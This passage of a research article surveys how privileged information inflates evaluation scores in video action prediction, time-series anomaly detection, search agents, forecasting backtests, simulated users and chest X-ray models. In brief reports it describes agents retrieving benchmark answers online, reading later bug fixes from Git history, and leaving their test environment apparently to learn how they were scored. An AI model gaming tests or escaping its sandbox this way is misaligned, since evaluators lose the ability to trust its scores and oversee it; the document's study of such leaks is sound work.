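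The main dataset is Breakfast, a collection of videos of people preparing breakfast, with 47 kinds of action. The audit compares four conditions. Just before each new action begins, the model receives a short video clip and, in some conditions, a list of the actions so far.

| What the model receives | Next action correct (%) | Next action among its top five (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 21.7 | 54.3 |
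| Video and recognised history | 30.3 | 67.7 |
| Video and true history | 62.3 | 89.8 |
| True history, no video | 58.8 | 85.4 |

The gap is 32.0 points, with a 95% interval of 24.1 to 39.8 across four divisions of the data. None of the conditions includes future frames or the action to be predicted.

The blind baseline in the last row never sees the video before the prediction, yet it comes within 3.5 points of the oracle score of a supposed video-prediction system. An even simpler method, which looks up the action that most often follows the latest one, scored 47.3%, well above the 30.3% of the model that had to rely on video and a recognised history.

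Mohammadi and Rowlands tested whether any history would help, simply because recipes are predictable. They removed the video from both sides of the comparison and retrained the models. Accuracy was 32.5% with only a recognised history and 59.2% with only a true one, so most of the benefit depended on the history being correct.

The latest action matters most. In a separate experiment, a model with no history scored 23.8%. Adding one true label, for the action just completed, raised this to 51.0%, while adding one label from the recogniser raised it only to 27.4%. On one split of the data, the recogniser identified the latest action correctly in 447 of 1,240 cases. The next prediction was right 51.5% of the time in those cases and 20.6% in the others. Some of that difference may arise because videos that are easy to recognise are also easy to predict, but much of the gap probably comes from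 failing to recognise the latest action.

The gap also appeared with other model designs, ranging from 24.8 to 32.0 points across six, though three of these were tested on only two divisions of the data. In a model built to predict further ahead, the gap fell from 25.9 points for the next action to 12.1 points for the fifth.

### Separating the test from the training

The 32-point gap is between two models that were given different kinds of history in training as well as in the test. To separate these effects, Mohammadi and Rowlands tested each trained model with both kinds.

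| | Tested with recognised history (%) | Tested with true history (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with recognised history | 30.3 | 44.9 |
| Trained with true history | 23.8 | 62.3 |

The top row isolates the test-time effect, because both cells use the same trained model and differ only in the history it receives during the test. Accuracy rises from 30.3% to 44.9%, a gain of 14.6 points (95% interval 11.0 to 18.3).

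The 32.0-point gap, from 30.3% to 62.3%, reflects a change in both the training and test histories, so it includes the effect of training on true histories. That effect depends on which histories the test supplies. Training on true histories raised accuracy by 17.4 points (32.0 minus 14.6) when the test also supplied true histories, but lowered it by 6.5 points, from 30.3% to 23.8%, when the test supplied recognised ones.

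A likely reason is that a model trained on true histories learns to depend on them. On one split of the data, blanking the history lowered that model's score by 49.2 points and the other model's by 22.4. Unlike learning using privileged information, ordinary training on true histories does not prepare a model to work without them.

The bottom row matters most to a buyer. Suppose a developer trains and tests a model on annotated histories, publishes the score of 62.3%, and then ships the same model with a recogniser attached. Its accuracy in use would be about 23.8%, a drop of 38.5 points and hardly better than the 21.7% a model gets from video alone. The 32-point gap assumes the developer retrains the model for the histories it will get in use.

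### Removing the annotated boundaries

Even the recognised histories relied partly on annotations that a real camera system would not have. The main recogniser received past video already cut into separate actions, so it had to name each action but not work out where it began and ended. Each prediction also came at an annotated boundary, just before a new action started.

Mohammadi and Rowlands first removed the boundaries from the recogniser alone. The new version labelled short overlapping windows of video and merged neighbouring windows that had the same label. Prediction accuracy fell from 30.3% to 26.3%, which widened the gap to 36.0 points, so the original comparison had slightly understated the advantage of a true history.

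They then also stopped using the boundaries to decide when to ask each question. At fixed intervals, whatever the person was doing, the system had to predict the next action to start. They used annotations only to determine the correct answer and to supply the true history in the oracle condition. Accuracy was 21.5% with video alone, 28.1% with a recognised history and 47.5% with a true one, a gap of 19.4 points between the two kinds of history.

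The gap is smaller mostly because the oracle score fell from 62.3% to 47.5%. The questions also differ under the fixed schedule, so the difference between the two gaps does not cleanly measure how much the boundaries helped. But the control does show that the boundaries did not produce the whole gap.

### A better recogniser makes the gap smaller

A perfect recogniser would reproduce the true history and leave no gap, so a published gap is informative only with a description of the recovery procedure.

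To measure how much the recogniser's quality matters, Mohammadi and Rowlands added controlled amounts of noise to the recognised histories. As they reduced the noise, prediction accuracy rose from 26.4% to 31.5%. If the oracle score stayed the same, this rise would shrink the gap by about five points.

When the recogniser works without annotated boundaries, the same pattern appears across three datasets, with smaller gaps where the recogniser is more accurate. It labelled 44.4% of video windows correctly on Breakfast, 74.7% on 50 Salads, which shows people making salads, and 99.6% on GTEA, a small set of kitchen activities. The gaps were 36.0, 10.5 and 8.0 points respectively. The gap on GTEA is larger than expected, because a recogniser that is almost always right should leave almost none. One possible cause is the merging step, which turns two identical actions in a row into one. The pattern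 is suggestive at best, because there are only three datasets and they differ in many other ways.

### Where the gap nearly vanished

The next table gives the recogniser's results with annotated boundaries on all five datasets. Assembly101 shows people putting together and taking apart toy vehicles, and EPIC-100 shows unscripted kitchen work filmed with a head-mounted camera.

| Dataset | Video only (%) | Recognised history (%) | True history (%) | Gap (points) |
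|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 21.7 | 30.3 | 62.3 | 32.0 |
| 50 Salads | 40.7 | 46.0 | 53.7 | 7.7 |
| GTEA | 67.3 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 4.0 |
| Assembly101 | 21.3 | 18.9 | 19.4 | 0.4 |
| EPIC-100 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 15.0 | 0.3 |

The interval for Assembly101 runs from −3.4 to 4.2 points, so the data are compatible with no gap. The EPIC-100 result comes from a single run.

The true history barely helped on EPIC-100, and on Assembly101 the model did slightly worse with it than with video alone. The results on these last two datasets therefore don't show that the recognisers were good enough, because mistakes in the history would make little difference to a model that gains almost nothing from a perfect one.

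That may be because the model failed to learn to use the history, rather than because past actions are a poor guide to the next one in these videos. The paper reports that on Assembly101, choosing the action that most often follows the latest one gave the right answer 55.3% of the time, while the trained model scored only 19.4% with the whole true history. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not come from the same test items. If the model did fail to use the history, a stronger one might show a much larger gap on the same dataset.

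### Oracle scores as upper bounds

Mohammadi and Rowlands acknowledge limits on how far their results generalise. They did not use the strongest modern recognisers, and most of the controls cover only Breakfast. For GTEA, Assembly101 and EPIC-100, they built their own tests for the audit instead of using the official benchmarks. The datasets also differ in their videos, their lists of actions and the models used to process the images, so they cannot explain why the gap is large on one dataset and small on another.

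They did try one established test, in which a model sees the first fifth of a salad-making video and predicts the actions that follow. The gaps were all in the expected direction and ranged from 2.0 to 5.2 points, depending on how far ahead the model had to predict. But accuracy was very low (4% to 12%), and every interval included zero when they treated each division of the data as one observation. This is weak support for the claim that the problem extends to standard benchmarks, and the evidence from Breakfast is much stronger.

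They consider oracle scores useful as upper bounds, because they indicate how much a system could gain from better recognition. On Breakfast, the large gap suggests that a developer should work on the recogniser before improving the predictor. They ask only that researchers who test with true histories report the oracle score separately from a matched score without the privileged information. This request is one item on their seven-question checklist.

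An upper bound needs to match the system it describes. For the Breakfast model trained on recognised histories, perfect recognition would raise accuracy to 44.9%, but reaching 62.3% would also require retraining. An oracle score is also not guaranteed to be the highest available. On Assembly101, the model with video alone scored 21.3%, nearly two points above the model that also had the true history.

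## Anomaly detectors whose alarms were corrected with the labels

The video models received privileged information as input. In time-series anomaly detection, it often enters only during scoring, when a script uses the labels to correct the detector's alarms before counting them.

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the water level in a tank recorded every second. An anomaly detector scores each moment for how abnormal it looks. Faults and attacks usually last a while, so the labels mark each incident as a run of consecutive anomalous moments.

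The simplest test compares alarms with labels moment by moment, which can look harsh. If a pump fails for five hours and the detector flags ten minutes of the failure, recall is only 3%, although the operator got a warning. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection via Variational Auto-Encoder for Seasonal KPIs in Web Applications*, introduced a correction called point adjustment, which works as follows:

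1. The detector's scores and a threshold produce a list of flagged moments.
2. The script looks up where each incident starts and ends in the labels.
3. If the detector flagged at least one moment of an incident, the script marks every moment of that incident as flagged.
4. The script leaves alarms outside the incidents unchanged and computes precision, recall and F1 from the corrected list.

The correction can turn missed moments into hits, but it never adds a false alarm or removes a hit. Precision, recall and F1 can therefore only rise or stay the same. *Unsupervised anomaly detection in time-series* (Mejri, Lopez-Fuentes and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which recall rises from 0.20 to 0.79, precision from 0.75 to 0.92 and F1 from 0.32 to 0.85 for the same detector output.

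### What random alarms score

Suppose a series has 30,000 moments and ten incidents of 300 moments each, so incidents fill 10% of it. A detector ignores the data and flags 1% of moments at random. On average, 30 of its alarms fall inside incidents and 270 outside. The chance that it flags at least one moment of a given incident is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

so it hits about 9.5 of the ten incidents, and the script credits it with all their moments.

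| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous moments flagged | 30 | 2,853 |
| Normal moments flagged | 270 | 270 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| Recall | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| F1 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

The effect depends on long incidents. If each incident lasted ten moments and incidents still filled 10% of the series, the adjusted F1 would be about 0.16. Sørbø and Ruocco (2023), in *Navigating the Metric Maze*, point out that incidents were much shorter in the paper that introduced the method than in some datasets later researchers applied it to.

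In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) ran this test on five standard datasets. SWaT and WADI come from water systems, MSL and SMAP from NASA spacecraft, and SMD from computer servers.

| Dataset | F1 of random scores, plain | F1 of random scores, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 0.216 | 0.969 |
| WADI | 0.109 | 0.965 |
| MSL | 0.190 | 0.931 |
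| SMAP | 0.227 | 0.961 |
| SMD | 0.080 | 0.804 |

With adjustment, random scores beat every published method in the comparison on all the datasets except SMD. So an adjusted F1 above 0.9 on these datasets is not evidence that a detector works.

Adjustment also changes how detectors rank, because it raises some scores much more than others. When Mejri and colleagues tested eight methods on MSL, adjustment raised the F1 of isolation forest, an older technique, from 0.17 to 0.55 and moved it from seventh place to second. The top method, a neural network called MTAD-GAT, rose only from 0.60 to 0.64.

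### Whether one alarm per incident is enough

The usual defence of point adjustment justifies the random detector's recall of 0.95, but not raising its precision from 0.10 to 0.91. The defence is that an operator needs only one alarm per incident, because a person who looks into it can find the rest of the incident. That is a good reason to count an incident as caught after one alarm, but the operator would still receive 300 alarms, 270 of them false.

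Sørbø and Ruocco make this argument with a smaller example. A detector raises two short alarms, one inside a long incident and one outside it. The plain F1 is 0.17 and the adjusted F1 is 0.95. By the operator's argument, precision should be 0.5 because half the alarms were right, and recall should be 1 because the detector caught the only incident, which gives an F1 of 0.67.

They recommend the composite F-score, which combines precision counted in moments with recall counted in incidents. The random detector above would score 0.18 on it. If both were counted in incidents, a detector could score perfectly by flagging the whole series, because its one long alarm would overlap every incident. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024), a benchmark designed around industrial use, keeps the adjustment but counts each incident once, however long it lasts.

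The operator defence also assumes that the alarm comes in time and that the operator can see what caused it. Point adjustment credits a detector with all five hours of a failure even if the first alarm comes in the last minute. Some researchers therefore count an incident as detected only if the detector flags it within the incident's first few moments. With a limit of five moments, the random detector would catch 5% of incidents instead of 95%, and its F1 would fall to about 0.09. Sørbø and Ruocco cite the objection that an operator who gets a brief alarm during a long, subtle anomaly may look at the data and find nothing wrong.

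Kim, Choi and colleagues proposed PA%K to address this last problem. It adjusts an incident only if the detector has flagged at least K% of it. With K at 20, random alarms at a 1% rate would almost never flag enough of an incident to trigger the adjustment. A random detector that flagged a quarter of all moments would usually trigger it, but its many false alarms would limit its F1 to about 0.47.

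### Choosing the threshold with the test labels

Researchers who use point adjustment often also use the labels to choose a threshold, trying every threshold on the test set and reporting the highest F1. Xu and colleagues gave "best F-scores" of 0.75 to 0.9 in their abstract, and the practice continues. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) reports the maximum point-adjusted F1 over all thresholds, alongside a stricter score with a five-moment limit. According to *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), the official code for TSB-AD, a current benchmark, also reports the best plain F1 unless the user fixes a threshold.

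The argument for choosing each detector's threshold with the test labels is that any detector can be used with any thresholding rule, so a fair comparison should show each detector at its best. This is reasonable for ranking detectors, but the resulting F1 is still an oracle score, because an operator has to set the threshold in advance. The same is true for anyone who uses a lie detector on a language model.

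Choosing the threshold this way also guarantees a minimum score. A low enough threshold flags every moment, which gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to p, the share of moments that are anomalous. The best F1 therefore cannot be lower than

2p ÷ (1 + p)

Mejri and colleagues list p as 12.14% for SWaT, 10.48% for MSL and 12.82% for SMAP, which gives minimums of 0.217, 0.190 and 0.227. Kim, Choi and colleagues found plain scores within 0.001 of these values for random detectors on the same datasets. The best threshold for a random detector evidently flagged almost everything.

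Point adjustment makes the best threshold for random alarms much higher, and a researcher can find it using the test labels. On the invented series, a random detector would have an adjusted F1 of 0.41 if it flagged 0.1% of moments and 0.69 if it flagged 10%. A researcher who tried every threshold would find that flagging about 1% works best and report an adjusted F1 of at least 0.93.

In *NV-Tesseract-AD*, an October 2026 paper from NVIDIA, Gautam, Ravikiran and colleagues measured how much their detector's score improved with an oracle threshold, the threshold that scores best against the test labels. The detector had an F1 of about 0.16 with a standard label-free method of setting the threshold, and 0.244 with the oracle threshold. On three other datasets, when the detector used its standard, slower sampling procedure, the oracle threshold gave scores 1.5 to 2.6 times as high as the label-free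 methods did. They state that the oracle results are bounds for analysis, and use them to argue that setting the threshold is now a bigger problem than the model itself.

The score of 0.16 may be worse than the score from flagging every moment as anomalous. The paper describes the test set as 5,000 anomalous and 45,000 normal moments, and flagging everything in that set would score 0.18. But the paper also gives an anomaly rate of 1.18%, at which flagging everything would score 0.02.

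Gautam and colleagues use the test labels to correct the alarms, though not to set the threshold. Their main metric is point-adjusted F1, and their headline result is 0.984 on NAB, a collection of labelled series. Sørbø and Ruocco explain that NAB's labels mark a window on both sides of each anomaly's start, and that the windows together cover 10% of the data. The human labellers considered at least half of the moments labelled anomalous to be normal. One alarm anywhere in a window counts as detecting every moment in it, so the 0.984 means little without the score of random alarms on the same data.

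### Replacement metrics and the best of many runs

Researchers have proposed many replacements for point-adjusted F1. Some drop the single threshold, such as the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall. Volume under the surface (VUS) also gives partial credit for near misses by adding buffers of different widths around each incident. One version is based on AUROC (VUS-ROC) and another on precision and recall (VUS-PR). Affiliation-F1 scores alarms by their distance from the nearest incident.

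Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection*, compared more than 20 metrics and found that some were up to ten times better than others at distinguishing real detectors from random ones. Point adjustment and NAB's scoring rule were among the weak ones.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, July 2026) tested the main replacement metrics more aggressively. Most earlier evidence of their robustness came from their inventors, and Lyu had invented none of them. The main test used the UCR archive, which has 250 series with one incident each. For each series, Lyu generated 41 no-skill detection attempts, such as pure noise, a slowly drifting random walk or a single spike in a random place. A metric failed on a series if the best of N such attempts scored at least 90% as high as the best of six real detectors. The table shows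 how often metrics failed.

| Metric | One attempt (% of series) | Best of 10 (%) | Best of 41 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation-F1 | 11 | 60 | 98 |
| AUROC | 4 | 25 | 60 |
| VUS-ROC | 4 | 25 | 60 |
| VUS-PR | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| PA%K, K = 50 | 2 | 8 | 14 |

On a single run, all the replacements failed far less often than point-adjusted F1. When Lyu reported only the best of three runs, affiliation-F1 failed on a quarter of the series. With the best of all 41 runs, it failed on more series than point-adjusted F1, which failed on about 76%.

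Picking the best run can raise AUROC, even though no choice of threshold can. Each series has only one incident, so a random walk that happens to be high during that incident ranks most of its moments above the rest of the series, and with enough attempts one will. Picking the best run inflates precision-based metrics less because the incident typically fills only 0.34% of the series. Even a random detector that scores the incident highly usually gives high scores to many normal moments too, which sharply lowers its precision. Affiliation-F1 fails because it gives so much credit for being near an incident that even a single random attempt typically scores 0.68.

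Lyu's test probably exaggerates the effect of ordinary selective reporting, because it picks the best attempt separately for each series. A researcher who picked one run for the whole archive would gain much less, since lucky and unlucky results would largely cancel out across the series. The results also varied between datasets. On SMD, where the real detectors did well, the best of 41 attempts rarely matched them on any of the metrics in the table. On NAB, even VUS-PR failed on 25% of the series. Lyu did not test the two water datasets, SWaT and WADI.

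Researchers have not agreed on a replacement for point-adjusted F1. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026), an October survey, strongly advises against point-adjusted F1 and favours affiliation-based metrics and both versions of VUS. Lyu's results support VUS-PR but give reason to distrust the others unless a paper reports the number of runs. Some papers report old and new metrics together. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026), for example, gives plain F1, point-adjusted F1 and PA%K averaged over all values of K.

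Another option is to correct any metric for chance. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) applies this idea to VUS, whose score can rise with wider buffers even if the detector gets no better at locating incidents. The general formula is

adjusted score = (score − average random score) ÷ (maximum score − average random score)

On the invented series, where random alarms average an F1 of 0.93 after point adjustment, a detector with an F1 of 0.95 would have a chance-corrected score of 0.29. The correction assumes the detector's score comes from a single run. If researchers report the best of ten runs, they should compare it with the best of ten random runs.

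## Agents and forecasters that could find the answer during the test

In anomaly detection, usually only the scoring script has access to the labels. An AI agent, a model that can search, open files and run programs by itself, sometimes finds the answer in the test environment. This affects the score much as memorising the answer in training would, but testers can tell the two apart by cutting off the agent's access, because the agent can still give a memorised answer without it.

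The plainest case is a prompt with the answer in it. Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, tested agents that look up values in the datasheets of electronic components, such as the supply voltage of a pressure sensor. The agent receives a request for one value, searches the document with its tools and submits what it found. The main test had 25 such values from three components. Late in development, a code review found that the prompt gave the answers away by two routes:

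- The program that wrote the prompt copied in the whole record for each test item. The record included the expected value, the page and sentence it came from, the strings that a correct answer had to contain, and the scoring tolerance.
- The people who compiled the items had also written a short description of each one, and most of the descriptions mentioned the number.

Ye and Lin restricted the prompt to a list of permitted fields, rewrote the descriptions, and added 12 automatic tests to stop the fault from returning. They also reworded one item whose stated operating condition happened to equal its answer. When they reran everything, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got all 25 values right in each of three runs. Qwen3.6-27B got 23, 19 and 15, mostly because of a problem in the software that served it. Ye and Lin published no scores from before the repair, so the privileged-information gap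 is unknown.

An earlier incident suggests that the effect could have been large. During development, an output setting disabled a Qwen model's tools, so it could not open the datasheets, yet it submitted the right value for every item. The prompt had not yet been repaired, so the values probably came from there. When Ye and Lin later withheld the documents from a newer Qwen model, using the repaired prompt, it gave five answers, all wrong. Claude got 7 of the 25 right without the documents. Six of those were for the most widely documented component, which suggests memory from training.

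New runs could not undo every effect of the leak, because Ye and Lin had chosen the items, the required strings and the pass thresholds while the prompt still contained the answers. They therefore had a second person derive the required strings again from the datasheets alone, and the two versions matched on 21 of the 25 items.

The agents also had access to physical measurements of some of the components, which were another possible source of the answers. Claude consulted the measurement tools before submitting a value in 80% of cases, and GPT-5.1 did so in all of them. When Ye and Lin withheld these tools until after submission, both models still got everything right.

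### Web pages that contain the benchmark

An agent with a search tool can find the answer even if the prompt doesn't contain it, because researchers publish their benchmarks online and other people copy them. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, named the problem and measured it on three Perplexity search agents. The agents retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, on about 3.4% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, about 1% from SimpleQA (a set of short factual questions), and 2% to 4% from GPQA. In one logged case, an agent compared its own wrong answer with the one in the dataset and switched to the dataset's answer.

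Accuracy was higher on the affected questions from Humanity's Last Exam, but those questions might have been easier. Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. Because this affected only 3.4% of the questions, the total score changes by only about half a point, though that could still reorder a close leaderboard. Other sites remained open, so the half point reflects the effect of one website, not of published answers in general. Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page.

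In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks on any website. They used medical questions, which exam-preparation sites copy widely, and graded each leak by what the agent had found: a link to a site likely to host the benchmark, a page with the question's text but no answer, or a page with both. Most of their tests used Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba. The table's last column, calculated from their counts, excludes every question for which the agent found a page with the answer.

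| Test | Questions | No search (%) | With search (%) | Answer page found (% of questions) | With search, those questions left out (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0 | 91.3 | 2.7 | 91.1 |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 92.0 | 94.9 | 7.7 | 94.6 |
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5 | 87.3 | 24.3 | 84.7 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.5 | 40.6 | 0.9 | 40.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 149 | 15.4 | 24.8 | 2.0 | 23.3 |
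| Medbullets | 298 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 3.0 | 75.8 |

On most of these tests, published answers account for little of the benefit of search. The exception is MedMCQA, which draws its questions from Indian medical entrance exams. The agent found the published answers to nearly a quarter of these questions and got 95% of that group right. Leaving that group out lowers its score by about 2.5 points. If the agent would otherwise have answered those questions only as well as it did without search, finding the answers raised its score by about 5.5 points. Either way, most of the 15-point gain from search remains.

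Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on Humanity's Last Exam, which seems to be the difference between 24.8% accuracy on all 149 questions and 20.8% on the 77 for which the agent never saw even a suspicious link. But the agent found the answer to only three questions, and their results suggest that milder leaks do not reliably help. On MedMCQA, accuracy was only 62% on questions for which the agent had found the question's text without the answer, perhaps because it searches longest when a question is hard.

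An agent may find an answer page it didn't need. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added little.

### What a deployed agent may look up

If users will have an agent that searches the web, a test with search switched off measures a different product. Perplexity's most thorough agent scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and much of that gain may carry over to real use. The privileged information is the published answer to the exact test question. A doctor with a new patient can look up symptoms and drug interactions, but no website has the answer for that particular patient.

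A fair comparison therefore keeps the search tool but removes the pages that contain the benchmark, as Han and colleagues did for one site. They also limited the search to pages from before each benchmark's release, which lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. A date limit removes copies of the benchmark wherever they are, but it also removes legitimate newer pages, so the drop in scores reflects both effects.

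Whether a page counts as a leak sometimes depends on what the test is meant to show. Valyu, a research agent that seems to search curated sources, found no answer pages for the 100 MedQA questions, but Wang and colleagues report a 78% leakage rate for it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from the abstracts of medical papers. If the product is meant to find what the literature says, locating the right paper is the task, and counting it as a leak is too strict. But the same paper is privileged information when the claim is that the agent can weigh evidence on a question no paper has settled.

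### Repositories that contained the later fix

SWE-bench, a benchmark for programming agents, gives an agent a real bug from an open-source project and a copy of the code from before the fix. In 2025, users found that some copies still contained the project's later history. Git, the software that records a project's changes, keeps newer versions even when the visible files are set back to an earlier date. An agent could list the later changes and read how the project's programmers had fixed the bug. To fix this, the benchmark's maintainers removed the later history from the copies.

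Programmers routinely read old changes, so blocking Git entirely would have been the wrong fix. Only changes made after the bug report are privileged, because they don't exist yet when someone starts work on a newly reported bug.

Researchers can also check after the test whether an agent found the solution. *Agent2World* (2025) describes a system that writes programs to simulate small environments, with help from a web-search agent. The paper compares the reference programs with everything the search agent retrieved and reports no shared run of ten words or symbols in any of 50 tasks. This is good evidence against direct copying, although the check could miss a copy with renamed variables.

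Agents sometimes seek out such information. In August 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported on agents that had left their test environment, apparently mainly to learn how they were being scored.

### Forecasts of events that had already happened

The cleanest test of a forecaster is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, but that can take months or years. Researchers therefore often use a backtest, in which the system answers questions about past events using only information from before a cutoff date. If the system has a search tool, they usually enforce the cutoff with the search engine's date filter.

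In *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (September 2024), Phan, Zeng and colleagues announced a forecasting bot built on GPT-4o. They tested it on 177 past questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and limited its searches by date. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They called the bot superhuman, reasoning that crowds of forecasters are mostly superhuman themselves.

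Readers objected within days. One of the announcement's examples was whether Israel would attack Iran before May 2024. A commenter on *AI forecasting bots incoming*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, searched Google for that topic with a cutoff of October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from April 2024. The commenter later added that the bot's code did check the last-updated date shown on a page, though such dates may be unreliable.

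Danny Halawi, who had led an earlier study of AI forecasting, ran the bot's code on 324 newer questions and compared its Brier score with the crowd's. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141.

Halawi's result undermines the claim that the bot matches the crowd, but it is weak evidence about the search leak. He reused the bot's search code, so later information could have entered his test too. He also found that GPT-4o had information about events after its supposed training cutoff, such as the election of a new Speaker of the US House in late October 2023. A search filter would not remove this information because the model learned it in training.

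The original margin was also thin. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Brier scores were 0.0999 for the bot before a final adjustment to its probabilities, 0.0952 for the crowd and 0.0934 for the adjusted bot. FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* points out that the bot beat the crowd only after this adjustment, and suggests that the crowd's forecasts should be adjusted in the same way. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and declares the conflict of interest.

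*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how later information gets into backtests. Websites update old pages without changing the date, and sidebars show current headlines beside old articles. Search rankings can leak later information even when the pages themselves are unchanged, because a present-day search engine ranks them. For example, a search for "wuhan" limited to results from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic.

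A forecaster that knows the date of the test can also deduce some answers without searching. Suppose a researcher running a backtest in 2025 uses a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only be settled by 2025 if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had answers that could be deduced this way. They recommend using only questions for which either answer could be known by the time of the test.

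They acknowledge having no proof that fixing these faults would lower the published scores. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) later measured the search leak. They took 393 settled Metaculus questions, searched for each with the date filter set to the day the question opened, and had a language model grade about 100 pages per question. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One result for a 2021 question about North Korean missile tests was a database first published in 2017 that its owners updated through 2023.

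They then gave a forecasting model different sets of the Google pages. This test used 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, each with at least one page that revealed the answer.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Only pages with a strong hint or the answer | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Only pages that reveal the answer | 2.6 | 0.129 |

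With clean pages, the model scored barely better than it did with none, or than someone who always answers 50%. With a handful of leaked pages, it scored better than the Metaculus crowd's 0.141 in Halawi's test, although scores on different questions are not strictly comparable. The experiment probably exaggerates how much leaks affect an ordinary backtest, where many questions have no page that gives the answer and leaked pages are mixed with dozens of clean ones. The same model also graded the pages and made the forecasts, so if it misread a page, both the grade and the forecast could be wrong.

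Removing the leaked pages with a second filter only partly fixes the problem. Paleka and colleagues note that an article may have suggested the wrong answer before it was updated. That earlier version might have misled a forecaster working at the time, but the filter discards the whole article, which makes the test too easy. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching saved copies of the web from before the cutoff, though they did not test this.

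A test can keep models from looking up the answers by asking about events that haven't happened yet. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes ForecastBench, which sets new questions every two weeks and scores the answers as events unfold. A model could still copy the human forecasts it is compared with, so ForecastBench separates models that receive the current market forecast from models that don't.

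Live tests have also superseded the dispute about 2024. In early 2025, the best human teams still beat the bots on new Metaculus questions. More recently, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* cited Metaculus's comparisons of people and AIs to argue that AI has reached the level of the best human forecasters. The critics were right to distrust the 2024 backtest, but its faults are not evidence that AI forecasts badly now.

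### Simulated users who have seen the answer

An agent can also get the answer by asking for it. Many tests check whether an agent asks sensible questions when a request is unclear. A second language model usually plays the user, and if the testers give that model the reference answer, it may reveal more than a real person could.

Ghoroghchian, Scoccola and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data*, studied this with agents that turn requests into database queries. A request to "list the top earners", for example, leaves open how many people to list and what counts as earnings. A real user can settle both points but hasn't written the query, or there would be no reason to ask. They define the leak as

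leakage = success rate with the simulated user − success rate with a perfect user

where the perfect user reveals only what the agent's questions call for. Perfect users are not available, so in practice Ghoroghchian and colleagues replaced the simulated user's replies with fixed, approved ones and measured how much the success rate changed.

They then compared simulated users that could read the reference query with ones that could not, using two language models as the user on five datasets. Giving the user access to the query raised the leakage by up to 10.4 percentage points for an artificial agent that asks about every unclear detail. For the ordinary agent, which misses some of these details, the rise was at most 7.1 points and was distinguishable from zero in six of the ten combinations of model and dataset. They detected no change on one dataset, TACO.

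A simulated user can also be too generous without seeing the query, by treating an irrelevant question as if it addressed the unclear point. To test this, Ghoroghchian and colleagues showed the agent a request from a different task, so its questions should have earned little credit. On the AmbiQT dataset, the agent still got credit for about 71% of the unclear points when Google's Gemma 3 played the user, against 10% with Alibaba's Qwen3. With the correct requests, the agent's success rate was 69.3% with Gemma and 57.7% with Qwen. The comparison doesn't show how much of that difference came from undeserved credit and how much from better replies to good questions.

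## X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A hospital's equipment leaves traces in its X-rays, which are harder for testers to remove than an answer key in an agent's prompt. A model can use these traces to identify the hospital an image came from. If one hospital has far more sick patients than another, the image's origin alone is a strong predictor of the diagnosis.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, showed this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the 42,396 images from Mount Sinai, but in only 1.2% of the 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% of the 3,807 from Indiana University. Part of the difference was real, because most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines used on inpatients too unstable to travel to the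 radiology department, while Indiana's patients were all outpatients. The labels probably contributed too. At Mount Sinai, software assigned them from the radiologists' reports and counted pneumonia as present even if the radiologist only mentioned it as a possibility.

They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. The NIH and Mount Sinai test images came only from patients left out of training. The table gives the AUROC of each network.

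| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
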